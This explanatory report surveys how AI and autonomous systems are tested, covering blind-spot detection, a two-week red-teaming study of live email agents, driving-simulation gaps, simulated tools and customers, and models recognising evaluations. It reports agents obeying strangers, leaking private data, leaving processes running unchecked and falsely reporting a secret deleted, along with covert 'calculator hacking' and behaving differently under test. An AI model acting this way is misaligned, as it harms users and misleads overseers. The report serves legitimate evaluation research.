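A person can watch a system act in the world and step in. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) used such interventions to predict where an agent (a program that chooses actions) trained in simulation will fail. MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* gives the example of a car whose sensors can't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. More practice in the same simulator wouldn't help, because the two look identical to the software but call for different actions.

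The team's definition of a blind spot follows from this. Let s be a situation as the agent sees it, and let π(s) be the action it has learned to take there. Then s is a blind spot if

A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real situation r that looks like s to the agent,

where A is 1 if a supervisor would find the action unacceptable and 0 otherwise. One ambulance is enough to make "large white vehicle alongside" a blind spot.

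The supervisor will give conflicting feedback on such a situation. They may accept the car passing nine large white cars, then object when it fails to pull over for an ambulance. A majority vote would label this situation safe, and nearly every other situation too, because failures are rare.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a standard method for combining unreliable labels. It uses the average label for each situation as a first guess. It then estimates from these guesses how common blind spots are, and how often blind spots and safe situations each draw an objection. It revises the guesses using those estimates, and repeats both steps until the guesses stop changing.

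How much an objection proves depends on how the supervisor gives it. If the supervisor corrects the agent's own actions, a single objection is enough to identify a blind spot, but situations with no objections are harder to judge. Suppose one situation in ten is a blind spot, and a blind spot leads to an objection in one encounter out of ten. After five encounters without an objection, the chance that the situation is a blind spot is still about 6%, and after twenty it is about 1%. If the supervisor instead demonstrates the task while the agent compares what it would have done, a difference is weaker evidence of a blind spot, because both actions may be acceptable.

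The team then trains a classifier on these results to predict blind spots in situations the agent has not yet encountered. The deployed agent asks a person what to do whenever the classifier predicts a blind spot. Like the method for cats and dogs, this assumes that failures correlate with something the agent can detect, such as the size or colour of a vehicle.

The tests used two simple video games and a simulated supervisor. In one game, a bird flies between pipes and should stay low near copper ones, but the agent can't tell copper from steel. These are the results with a lenient supervisor, who objects only to the worse mistakes:

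| What the agent learned from | Reward | How often it asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, after the supervisor reviewed each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Nothing; it always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections gave a better result than everything except asking all the time. Surprisingly, careful review made the agent do worse than never asking (fourth row). An expert flies low from the start, and in those situations the agent's different choice is still harmless, so the review marked them as safe. The agent then flew high without asking and reached situations that no demonstration had covered.

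Good demonstrators avoid trouble, so their demonstrations contain little evidence about it. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that the original method had not worked well in some settings. They found that less expert demonstrations could help, because these covered a wider range of situations. They also improved the results by adding a few corrections to the demonstrations and treating each correction as a warning about the situations that would have come next, though the evidence still comes from two games.

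Asking a person also assumes that the person knows the answer. When the Waymo car in Austin requested help with a school bus, the person gave the wrong answer. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues) takes into account that people have blind spots too, and studies when the AI system and the person should each hand over to the other.

### Two weeks with live agents

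The best recent evidence for searching by hand comes from Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a memory that lasts between conversations. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine and an owner, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail in any way they could think of. The paper describes eleven cases of failure, which include these kinds:

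- Obeying strangers. The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as it did not look harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails.
- Leaking private data. An agent refused to give out a Social Security number but then passed on the whole email that contained it.
- Running without end. Two agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days, and some agents left background programs running with nothing to stop them.
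- Giving way to blame. An agent had published researchers' names without their consent. When one of them complained, it made larger and larger concessions, until it agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other people.

The best example in support of searching by hand began when a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. A grader that read only the agent's messages could have recorded the task as completed, and an AI auditor that makes up tool results would have had no real mailbox to check.

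People also noticed weakness in an apparent success. A researcher wrote to two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents rejected his claim, so a pass-or-fail test would have passed them. But they checked his story by contacting the account he said was stolen, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation.

Other attempts failed outright. One agent would not forge the sender of an email, no matter how the researcher presented the request, and another would not alter stored emails.

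The list doesn't show which model is safer, because different people tried different things on each agent. Not all the failures come from the models themselves. The agent that wiped its email did so after an incomplete installation, and better engineering could prevent that. Shapira and colleagues think other failures are more fundamental, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text and has no reliable way to tell which to obey.

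### Cost, similar testers and repeatability

Searching by hand takes a lot of labor. The agent study took twenty researchers two weeks, even if none of them worked on it full time. A developer could run a cheap automated search such as ProbeLLM before every update, but could probably run a study like this one only before a major release.

Testers who resemble each other tend to try the same things. The agents' testers came from one laboratory and its collaborators, and many of their attempts involved impersonation, manipulation or wasted computing, topics that AI researchers read about. A school secretary would have asked the agents for different things. A paid crowd is more varied, but the first version of *Beat the Machine* shows that a crowd readily looks for the easiest way to get paid.

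Results are also harder to repeat than in a simulation. Each conversation with a live agent could alter its memory, so the next tester met a slightly different agent. The team upgraded OpenClaw during the study, after bugs had kept scheduled tasks from running. Even the people present could misread events. One owner saw two agents replying to each other without pause, panicked and shut one down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. This incident led the researchers to try to cause an endless conversation on purpose. In their first attempt the agent stopped by itself, and only the fourth produced the nine-day exchange.

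Finally, Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such agents are vulnerable, not to estimate how often they fail, so the eleven cases give no failure rate.

### People to discover, a sample to measure

Supporters of searching by hand can accept most of this and divide the work, using people to discover each kind of failure and a sample of real use to measure how common it is. *Beat the Machine* offers some evidence that the two methods complement each other. A model trained on the errors players found was little use on errors from the random check, and vice versa, so a firm that used only one method would have missed much of what the other found.

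The division works best when a failure is easy to recognise once someone has named it, as with false reports of finished work. OpenAI's graders already count these in ChatGPT conversations, but the sample leaves out its coding agent and developers' traffic, which are closer to what the live agents were doing. Rare failures may take more work to measure than to discover. To estimate what share of hate speech its classifier misses, a firm would again have to read about 20,000 random pages for each miss.

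Programs are also taking over some of the discovery. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Dawson and colleagues in which language models attacked other AI systems. The best model solved 61% of the 70 challenges, and on difficult ones the models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators. These results strongly support using programs once someone has set the goal. They are weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought of, because the designers of a challenge have already decided what counts as solving it. The owner who checked his mailbox had no such goal, but once he had found the email, a program could repeat the check on every new version.

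## The case for confining use to tested conditions

Testers cannot be sure that any of the searches described so far has found every blind spot. Many safety engineers therefore start by declaring the conditions in which a system may operate. They test it systematically in those conditions and keep it inside them. If the system leaves them anyway, it must warn someone or hand over control. An undiscovered weakness outside the declared conditions then does little harm, because nobody uses the system there.

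Aircraft makers already confine use to tested conditions. They can specify the altitudes, speeds and weather a plane may fly in, and a pilot who stays within those limits doesn't need to know every way the plane could fail beyond them. A developer can nearly always make a system safer by declaring narrower conditions, but this also rules out some uses, and a system with too few uses isn't worth buying.

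### The four kinds of scenario in ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard for this kind of safety work, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers systems that work as designed but are still dangerous, for instance because they can't perceive their surroundings correctly. ISO notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken component.

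The standard divides driving scenarios according to whether the engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Waymo's school buses can serve as an illustration:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops at a red light, as in many earlier tests | The car passes a stopped school bus, and Waymo knows it |
| Unknown | Nobody foresaw the situation, but the car copes | The car would pass a stopped school bus, and nobody has noticed yet |

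Engineers try to shrink both unsafe groups. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how finding a hazard moves it from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe, and fixing it moves it to known and safe. Finding a hazard protects nobody until someone acts on it. The possible measures ISO lists include changing the system, restricting its functions and handing over authority, so engineers who can't repair a weakness can narrow the conditions of use instead.

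Unknown scenarios are harder to deal with because nobody can assess them one by one. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that developers must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough. Developers can look for unknown scenarios by varying features of known ones, systematically or at random. The number of scenarios still unknown does not by itself determine the remaining risk. A thousand unknown hazards that each arise once in ten million hours of driving will together arise once in ten thousand hours, while a single hazard that arises once in a thousand hours will occur ten times as often as all of them combined.

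Developers can count the hazards they have found but not the ones that remain. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) contains no method for measuring the set of hazardous scenarios. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk instead. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the aim is to reduce unknown hazards "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort", so people can disagree about when to stop.

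Because some hazards will remain, developers must also plan before release how to monitor vehicles in service. ISO added a chapter on this in the 2022 edition and is now preparing a second edition, according to ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*. Reports from outside the company also matter. The regulator learned of Waymo's school-bus incident in Atlanta from the press, and Austin's school district documented other such incidents.

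### How many combinations to test

Suppose a driving system's operating conditions have ten features, such as weather, light and road surface, and each feature has four possible values. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Simulating each one for a minute would take two years. Real systems can face many more. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of possible conditions and scenarios for a military system at "billions to trillions".

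Pairwise testing is a compromise that needs far fewer tests. It requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one test. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair of features has 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed, and in practice a few dozen are enough.

A smaller example shows how this works. Three features with two values each make eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

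| Test | Weather | Light | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Dry |
| 2 | Clear | Night | Wet |
| 3 | Fog | Day | Wet |
| 4 | Fog | Night | Dry |

A system that fails only in fog, at night, on a wet road would pass all four tests. Ten features give 7,680 possible combinations of three values, and 30 tests can include at most 3,600 of them. Covering them all takes at least 64 tests, which is still a manageable number, but those tests can miss a failure that depends on four or five features.

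Pairwise testing can also miss a failure in a pair it covers. If a system fails on half of its foggy night drives, a single test has an even chance of missing the problem. Testing more combinations also doesn't help with a feature that nobody listed. A tester who varied only weather, light and road surface would never have tested how a Waymo car responds to a school bus.

### Generating images for declared conditions

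Testers can easily list rare combinations but may have no pictures of them. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) solves this by generating the pictures. Its method, PromptAttack, has four steps.

1. Experts list the features of the operating conditions and the values that each can take.
2. A program selects combinations so that every set of three values from different features occurs at least once.
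3. The program turns each combination into a short description, and an image generator makes 16 pictures from it.
4. The classifier labels the pictures, and the program ranks the combinations by the classifier's median confidence in the correct answer, lowest first. Using the median keeps a few badly generated pictures from deciding the result.

They tried this on five classifiers using pictures of minivans, varying the viewpoint, the weather, the background, and the van's size and colour. The program tested 1,230 of the 18,720 possible combinations, or about 7%.

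One of the worst cases was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. An older classifier, VGG16, labelled 25% of these pictures as snowploughs. The team suggests that snowploughs are more often orange and more often photographed in snow, and that the view from behind hides the fact that the minivan has no plough. Another classifier still recognised the minivan when the team changed one feature at a time, but with all the changes together it labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures as snowploughs. It took at least three features to explain most of the variation in these errors, so pairwise testing could have found the problem only by luck.

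Metzen and colleagues then checked the result on 16 real photographs that matched the description. The classifiers called between six and eight of them snowplows, which confirms that the weakness is real. One classifier, ConvNeXt-B, had made this mistake on only 1% of the generated pictures but made it on six of the 16 photographs. Sixteen hand-picked photographs can't establish a failure rate, but the gap suggests that generated pictures are better for finding a weakness than for measuring it.

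The method also depends on the image generator. If the generator draws something else when asked for a minivan, a correct answer from the classifier looks like an error. If it can't draw some group of people, the method can't reveal that a classifier fails on them. The method was worse at finding planted weaknesses with newer versions of the generator than with an older one, apparently because the newer versions followed the descriptions less faithfully. Some conditions, such as a particular arrangement of objects, are also hard to describe in words.

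### The gaps between tests

Even thorough testing leaves most combinations of conditions untried, so testers have to interpolate, which means assuming that the system behaves between tested points much as it does at them. Interpolation works well for brakes, so an engineer who has measured a car's stopping distance at 40 and 60 kilometres per hour can estimate it at 50. But a learned system that detects pedestrians in light fog and in thick fog might still fail somewhere in between.

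The central objection to relying on declared conditions is that a learned system's behaviour may change too abruptly between tested points for testers to interpolate. The US Department of Defense's own test office raises this objection on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. It explains that comprehensive testing of a complex system is feasible only if testers can interpolate, and that machine learning has no underlying theory to support this.

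The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is written for government teams that test systems during development. It lists covering arrays, the sets of tests used in pairwise testing, among the standard techniques that may not be enough. Engineers usually know where to expect abrupt changes in a physical system's behaviour. Physics predicts, for example, that an aircraft's behaviour will change sharply near the speed of sound. For most learned systems, no theory predicts where such changes will occur, and unacceptable results can be scattered throughout the operating conditions instead of lying near the edges.

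A system can stay within its declared conditions and still enter a blind spot, which weakens the case for confining use. The case still holds in part, because declaring conditions excludes use outside them and leaves testers a smaller space to search more thoroughly.

The department's main response is to test average and worst-case performance separately. A planned set of tests across the conditions can measure the average. To find the worst cases, testers need to search between the planned tests, using each result to choose the next test, as in adaptive stress testing. For some models, they can also mathematically prove an upper limit on the error.

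The guidebook on autonomous systems adds boundary testing, in which a program searches a simulation for places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. Testers with a limited budget can then run their expensive live tests there. The method works only if behaviour changes abruptly in the same places in the simulation as in the real system.

### Catching failures while the system runs

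Since testing before release will miss some failures, both guidebooks also recommend run-time assurance, which means monitoring the system in use and stepping in when necessary. In the usual design, a capable but unreliable model works alongside a simpler, more dependable one. A third component, the decision module, chooses between them for each input. According to the Department of Defense, it might consider whether:

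- the system is in a state that was rare or absent in training;
- the input lies outside the range of the training and test data;
- the output lies outside the range seen in training;
- a very small change to the input would change the output sharply.

The second check detects unfamiliar inputs. A common detector turns each input into a vector and measures its distance from the training examples. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system abstains, meaning it withholds its answer and passes the case to a person or a simpler program.

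The choice of threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar. These are invented results for two thresholds:

| Threshold | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Unfamiliar inputs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| High | 600 | 400 | 990 | 38% |

Most alarms at the low threshold are false, and operators may start to ignore them. At the high threshold, the system answers 400 unfamiliar inputs without raising an alarm.

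A detector's miss rate depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester tries. A detector built for road scenes will easily reject a photograph of a kitchen but may still miss an unusual kind of fog. A buyer should therefore ask for miss rates on inputs just outside the declared conditions, where detection is hardest and mistakes are most likely to matter.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting inputs that the system gets wrong. Orange paint, snow and forests may all be common in the training data, so a detector might not flag a picture that combines them. Nor can it respond to anything its vectors leave out, such as a pedestrian hidden by fog.

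A monitor can avoid part of this problem by checking for danger instead of unfamiliarity. For example, it could brake whenever an obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance, regardless of why the main system failed to brake. This works only if the monitor can sense the obstacle, so a separate sensor helps. As in a simulation search, someone must also define danger exactly.

The Department of Defense is willing to accept weaker evidence about the main system if a validated monitor is on board. This is reasonable when the monitor enforces a simple limit that testers can check thoroughly, but riskier when it must recognise complicated conditions, because the monitor itself may then be hard to test and the evidence about the main system is already weaker. The department acknowledges that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

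A system also has to respond safely once it detects the problem. A car that drives into a sudden bank of fog can't safely switch itself off in the middle lane. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety requirements should include an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces a vehicle out of its operating conditions at short notice. Handing control to a person may not be safe enough, as the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin showed. The defence department tells testers to check whether inattention, fatigue, slow responses or bias would keep a human backup from doing the job.

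### General-purpose language models

This approach suits a general-purpose language model poorly, because nobody can list its operating conditions in much detail. Weather conditions for a car might reasonably be divided into four categories, but there is no such list for the subjects of conversations. Users can also change the subject, language or task with every message. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would be hard to set up too, since almost every long conversation is new in some way.

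Much of a general-purpose model's value also lies in uses that nobody planned. The Department of Defense gives the example of ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs, which somewhat surprised its developers. If they had limited it to operating conditions declared in advance, they might have excluded one of its most useful abilities. The department says the testing of generative AI is still in its infancy, and expects that testers will need to find out which unplanned tasks a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does the planned ones.

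A firm that deploys a language model can still set the conditions under which it will use the model. For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends certifying one task at a time and adding tasks as the evidence grows. A firm could likewise approve a model only for summarising English-language repair reports. If the reports come from its own technicians on a standard form, the firm can test the main variations and reject anything that doesn't fit the form. If members of the public can type whatever they like, any message may take the model outside its approved task, and the firm needs a monitor to detect when this happens.

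## Whether behaviour in a test carries over to use

Critics consider a simulated failure only a hypothesis until someone has seen it in reality, because the simulator may have caused it, while testers who search simulations already count it as a finding. For example, a simulator might make a wet road look like a mirror, and the car might brake for a reflection that no real camera would record.

Simulated successes can mislead too. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish false alarms from false confidence. A false alarm is a failure that happens only in the simulator, and it wastes engineers' time. False confidence arises when simulated conditions are easier than real ones, so the system passes tests that it would fail on the road. False confidence is harder to correct because a developer can check a reported failure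 but has little reason to recheck a test the system passed.

### Replaying simulated failures on a track

The most direct check is to find a failure in a simulator and then stage the same situation with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They built a detailed digital copy of part of the site and simulated a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated in the road and then walked on. The car ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. A search program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe.

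The team chose seven of these runs to stage on the track: two failures, three that were safe but close to failing, and two that were comfortably safe. A motorised pulley pulled a dummy across the road in place of the pedestrian. They drove each test several times, for 23 runs in all:

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 tests) | 1 | 14 |

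In one of the five repeated failures, the car hit the dummy.

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of unsafe simulated tests were also unsafe on the track. That figure is five out of eight track runs, from two tests run four times each. One test failed twice and the other three times, so both simulated failures also occurred on the track, but not in every run. A single safe track run therefore doesn't refute a simulated failure. But if a failure occurs in half of all runs, there is only about a 6% chance that four replays would all be safe.

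The unsafe run in the bottom row is a case of false confidence. In simulation, the car never came closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian. On the first track run it came within 1.94 metres, and on the next two it stayed about 6 metres away. The team picked this test because similar ones had failed in simulation, so they partly expected the result. None of the five runs of the comfortably safe tests was unsafe.

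The results don't show what share of simulated failures would recur outside simulation. The search found about 26 failures, but the team staged only two, both from the same cluster, partly because their equipment could not easily reproduce some of the others. They tested only one junction and one version of the software.

A failure can also recur for a different reason. After the track runs, the team replayed the car's logs to look for likely causes. The collision happened after the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run of the same test, the software apparently detected the dummy but kept switching between yielding and going ahead. Fixing only the detection would have left the other fault in place.

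Some of the differences between simulation and track came from imprecise staging, because a person started the dummy by hand. To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues measured what happened in four track runs and simulated each run five times with the measured values. They calculated the largest deviation between the real and simulated paths, counting a metre of distance and a second of delay equally. This deviation averaged between 5 and 11, compared with 1 to 4 among repeated simulations of the same run. They conclude that the simulator was realistic enough to suggest useful track tests but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

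Since then, researchers have worked more on narrowing the gap between simulation and reality than on counting how many failures carry over from one to the other. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, published in October 2026, 179 propose ways to make simulation and reality match better. While 107 compared what the sensors or the perception software picked up, only 34 measured a safety outcome such as collisions, and eight reported how often a system passed its tests or had to hand over control.

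Making simulated images look more like real ones doesn't necessarily make the test results more reliable. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result when the car is close to the point where it must brake. They ask for collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail, as the table above does for Fremont's team.

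### Screening cheaply and confirming at greater cost

Few developers could afford to stage every suspicious result on a track, so they can put a more accurate simulator in between. Multi-fidelity search looks for failures mainly in a cheap, simplified simulator and confirms them in a costly, more realistic one. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, describe a version in which a program learns to make a system fail, as in adaptive stress testing, but moves between simulators as it learns:

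1. The program starts in the cheapest simulator and counts how often it has tried each action in each situation.
2. Once it keeps meeting situations it has tried often enough, it moves to a more accurate simulator and takes what it has learned with it.
3. If it then keeps meeting situations that are unfamiliar in both simulators, it returns to the cheaper one to explore them.
4. At the end, it checks every failure against the most accurate simulator and discards any that could not happen there.

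When the accurate simulator's results differ from the faster one's, the program also corrects its model of the faster simulator, so it wastes less effort on later searches there.

Beard and Baheri tried this on a grid of 16 squares in which one agent tries to intercept another. Some squares contain puddles, where an attempt to move succeeds only 20% of the time. The less accurate simulator leaves out the effect of the puddles. Early in the search, their method found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search in the accurate simulator alone. The advantage disappeared as both searches learned the grid. A driving simulator has far more situations than this grid, and Beard and Baheri say their method needs more development before it can replace existing ones.

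Rerunning a fast simulator's failures in a slower, more accurate one removes false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the fast simulator missed. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 scenarios in the fast simulator, 200 fail, and 120 of those also fail in the slower one. The developer has avoided 9,800 slow runs and discarded 80 false alarms. But if 40 of the 9,800 scenarios that passed would have failed in the slower simulator, this check won't find them. Running a random 300 of the 9,800 in the slower simulator would reveal about one.

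Screening therefore works best when testers know where the cheap simulator is reliable. *SimFusion* (2026) describes a program that chooses between a cheap and a costly driving simulator. The paper first examines how consistently the two agree, because the program can choose sensibly only if their agreement follows a pattern. The right simulator also depends on what is being tested. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that practitioners described lighting, shadows and reflections as costly or difficult to reproduce. A simulator that leaves these out may still be good enough to test how a car plans its route through traffic, but not to test whether its cameras detect a pedestrian.

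Developers can also confirm a failure in a different simulator of similar quality. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) took failures found by a search across several simulators and reran each failure repeatedly in simulators the search had not used. A failure that appears in every simulator is less likely to be a quirk of one. But two simulators may share a simplification, such as tyres that always grip, and then both will be wrong in the same way. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators doesn't establish that they match reality.

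### Where a forecast goes wrong

A developer of language models can compare every forecast with what happened after release. Williams and colleagues, who forecast misbehaviour by replaying old ChatGPT conversations with a new model, also worked out where their errors came from. A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the test environment differs from the real service. To separate the two causes, the team compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

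| Rate | Conversations | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | People talking to GPT-5.2 | Simulated |
| Halfway rate | People talking to GPT-5.4 | Simulated |
| Actual rate | People talking to GPT-5.4 | Real |

Only the conversations change between the forecast and the halfway rate, so any difference comes from changed use, and any difference between the halfway rate and the actual rate comes from the environment, the only thing that changes there. Suppose the forecast for some misbehaviour is 10 per 100,000 replies, the halfway rate is 20 and the actual rate is 60. Changed use then accounts for a factor of 2 and the environment for a factor of 3, so the forecast is off by a factor of 6. The two errors can also cancel. If the actual rate had been 10, changed use would have doubled the rate and the environment would have halved it, so the forecast would have looked perfect despite both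 errors.

The team's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where a model does sums in the web browser while appearing to search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many.

Most of that error came from the test environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in use can therefore account for a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. They suspect the main reason was that they had generated the test replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

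The miss supports the critics of simulation, even though the inputs were real user messages and the model was the one OpenAI released. A difference in the surrounding software was enough to hide most of the behaviour. The miss also gives developers some hope, because they can correct faults in their test environment more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model.

The halfway rate is available only after release, because it needs conversations with the new model. Before release, a developer can run a similar check on the model already in service by replaying it in its own recent conversations and comparing the result with its known rate of misbehaviour. A large gap would reveal a fault in the environment before the developer relied on a forecast for the next model. The check could still miss a fault that affects only the new model.

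### Simulated tools for coding agents

The environment matters even more when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each reading or changing something outside the conversation. To replay such a task faithfully, testers would have to restore every file and service to its earlier state. They could let the new model act on live systems instead, but it might then cause the kind of harm the test is meant to predict, such as leaking or damaging real data.

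Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the results of the tool calls. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used its coding agent, Codex. With no further information, the tool simulator was easy to catch out, so they gave it four aids:

- the original session, so that it could answer an identical call with the identical result and reproduce accidents such as a lost connection;
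- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands;
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services, so that it could look up what a real call would probably have returned.

To measure realism, they showed another model the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, which is about what guessing would produce (50%). Each aid helped when used alone, and their benefits appeared to add up.

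The result depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 acted as both judge and tool simulator, and a different model or an experienced engineer might notice things it misses. The judge did pick out the real continuation 88% of the time when the simulator had no aids, so the result isn't simply due to a poor judge. The sessions may also have been easier than most to simulate, since the team used only those for which it had the complete state of the code.

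A simulator that is realistic on average may still not reproduce a rare misbehaviour at the right rate. It could produce convincing results in almost every session but never the rare error message that leads an agent to cover up a failure. The team therefore also compared rates of misbehaviour directly, and found that GPT-5.4's rates were similar when it repeated its own real sessions with simulated tools. This is better evidence than the judge's score that simulated sessions can forecast misbehaviour.

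### Nubank's simulated customers

Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, simulated the customers as well as the tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tests the chat agents that help customers with lost cards and deliveries. The bank used a simulator called Snowglobe, in which one language model plays a customer and also makes up the bank's responses when the agent uses a tool. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, the company that makes Snowglobe.

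The simulation exposed several problems before they reached customers, including failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the software needed to turn the model's output into tool calls. It also helped Nubank avoid changes that looked sensible. The bank made four revisions to a new agent for managing cards and used simulated chats to count how often each version transferred a customer to human staff unnecessarily. The original did so in 22.4% of chats. Three of the revisions raised the rate to between 28.8% and 34%, and one lowered it to 16%.

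In a live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the bank's older card-delivery agent. Customer satisfaction also rose sharply. But the simulation had compared the revisions with one another, while the live trial compared the new agent with the older, more limited one, so the trial doesn't test the predicted drop from 22.4% to 16%. Nubank also doesn't report live trials of the rejected revisions, so we don't know whether any of them would have worked well.

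A later use of the simulator is more persuasive. To replace the model behind the agent, Nubank screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated chats. Its eventual choice, Qwen3.5, did well on most measures but failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of chats, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. The bank reduced these failures by rewriting the agent's instructions before it tried the new model on customers. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

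Nubank compared the simulation with real chats for four versions of the older agent, scoring each version by its average failure rate on five checks. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two, so five of the six pairs were in the right order. A random ordering would do at least that well one time in six. A simpler simulator, which Nubank built for comparison by prompting a language model directly, did much worse and ranked the best version last.

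The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. In a typical simulated chat the customer wrote 111 words over six messages, compared with 19 words over three messages in a typical real chat. About a quarter of real customers sent only one message. An agent that misunderstands short, vague requests could therefore do well in simulation and badly in use. Seven of the bank's experts read 100 chats without knowing which were real, and classified 77 correctly.

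Nubank says the test doesn't cover how the bank's own systems behave, how quickly they respond, or what lasting effects the agent's actions have, because the simulator makes up the response to any tool call that would change the bank's records. If the agent orders a replacement card, for example, the simulator can return a message that the order succeeded. Other tests are needed to check whether the real system would have sent exactly one card.

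### Models that can tell they are being tested

An unrealistic simulator can give misleading results even if the system cannot recognise a test. Language models add another problem, because they may recognise a test and behave differently as a result. A model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its reasoning about being tested, is called evaluation awareness.

A 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured the ability by showing models transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. Williams and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-5.2, along with two measures of what the model wrote in its private reasoning:

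| Measure | In standard tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model writes that its conduct is being tested | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The standard tests in the first and third rows include coding tasks, mathematics problems and tests designed to provoke misconduct. The second row covers only the misconduct tests, because the team found no such remarks in the tests of ability.

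The copy in the first row was asked to decide between a test and real use, so its near-perfect score shows that the clues were there, not that the model had noticed them while working. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The second row comes closer to measuring whether the model noticed the clues while working, but it counts only thoughts that the model wrote down.

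When GPT-5.2 replied to old conversations in OpenAI's simulated service, all three measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use, so replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that the model is being tested. But a developer who wants to know what a model would do with access to a power station's controls has no real conversations to replay. The developer must invent a scenario, which is likely to contain clues.

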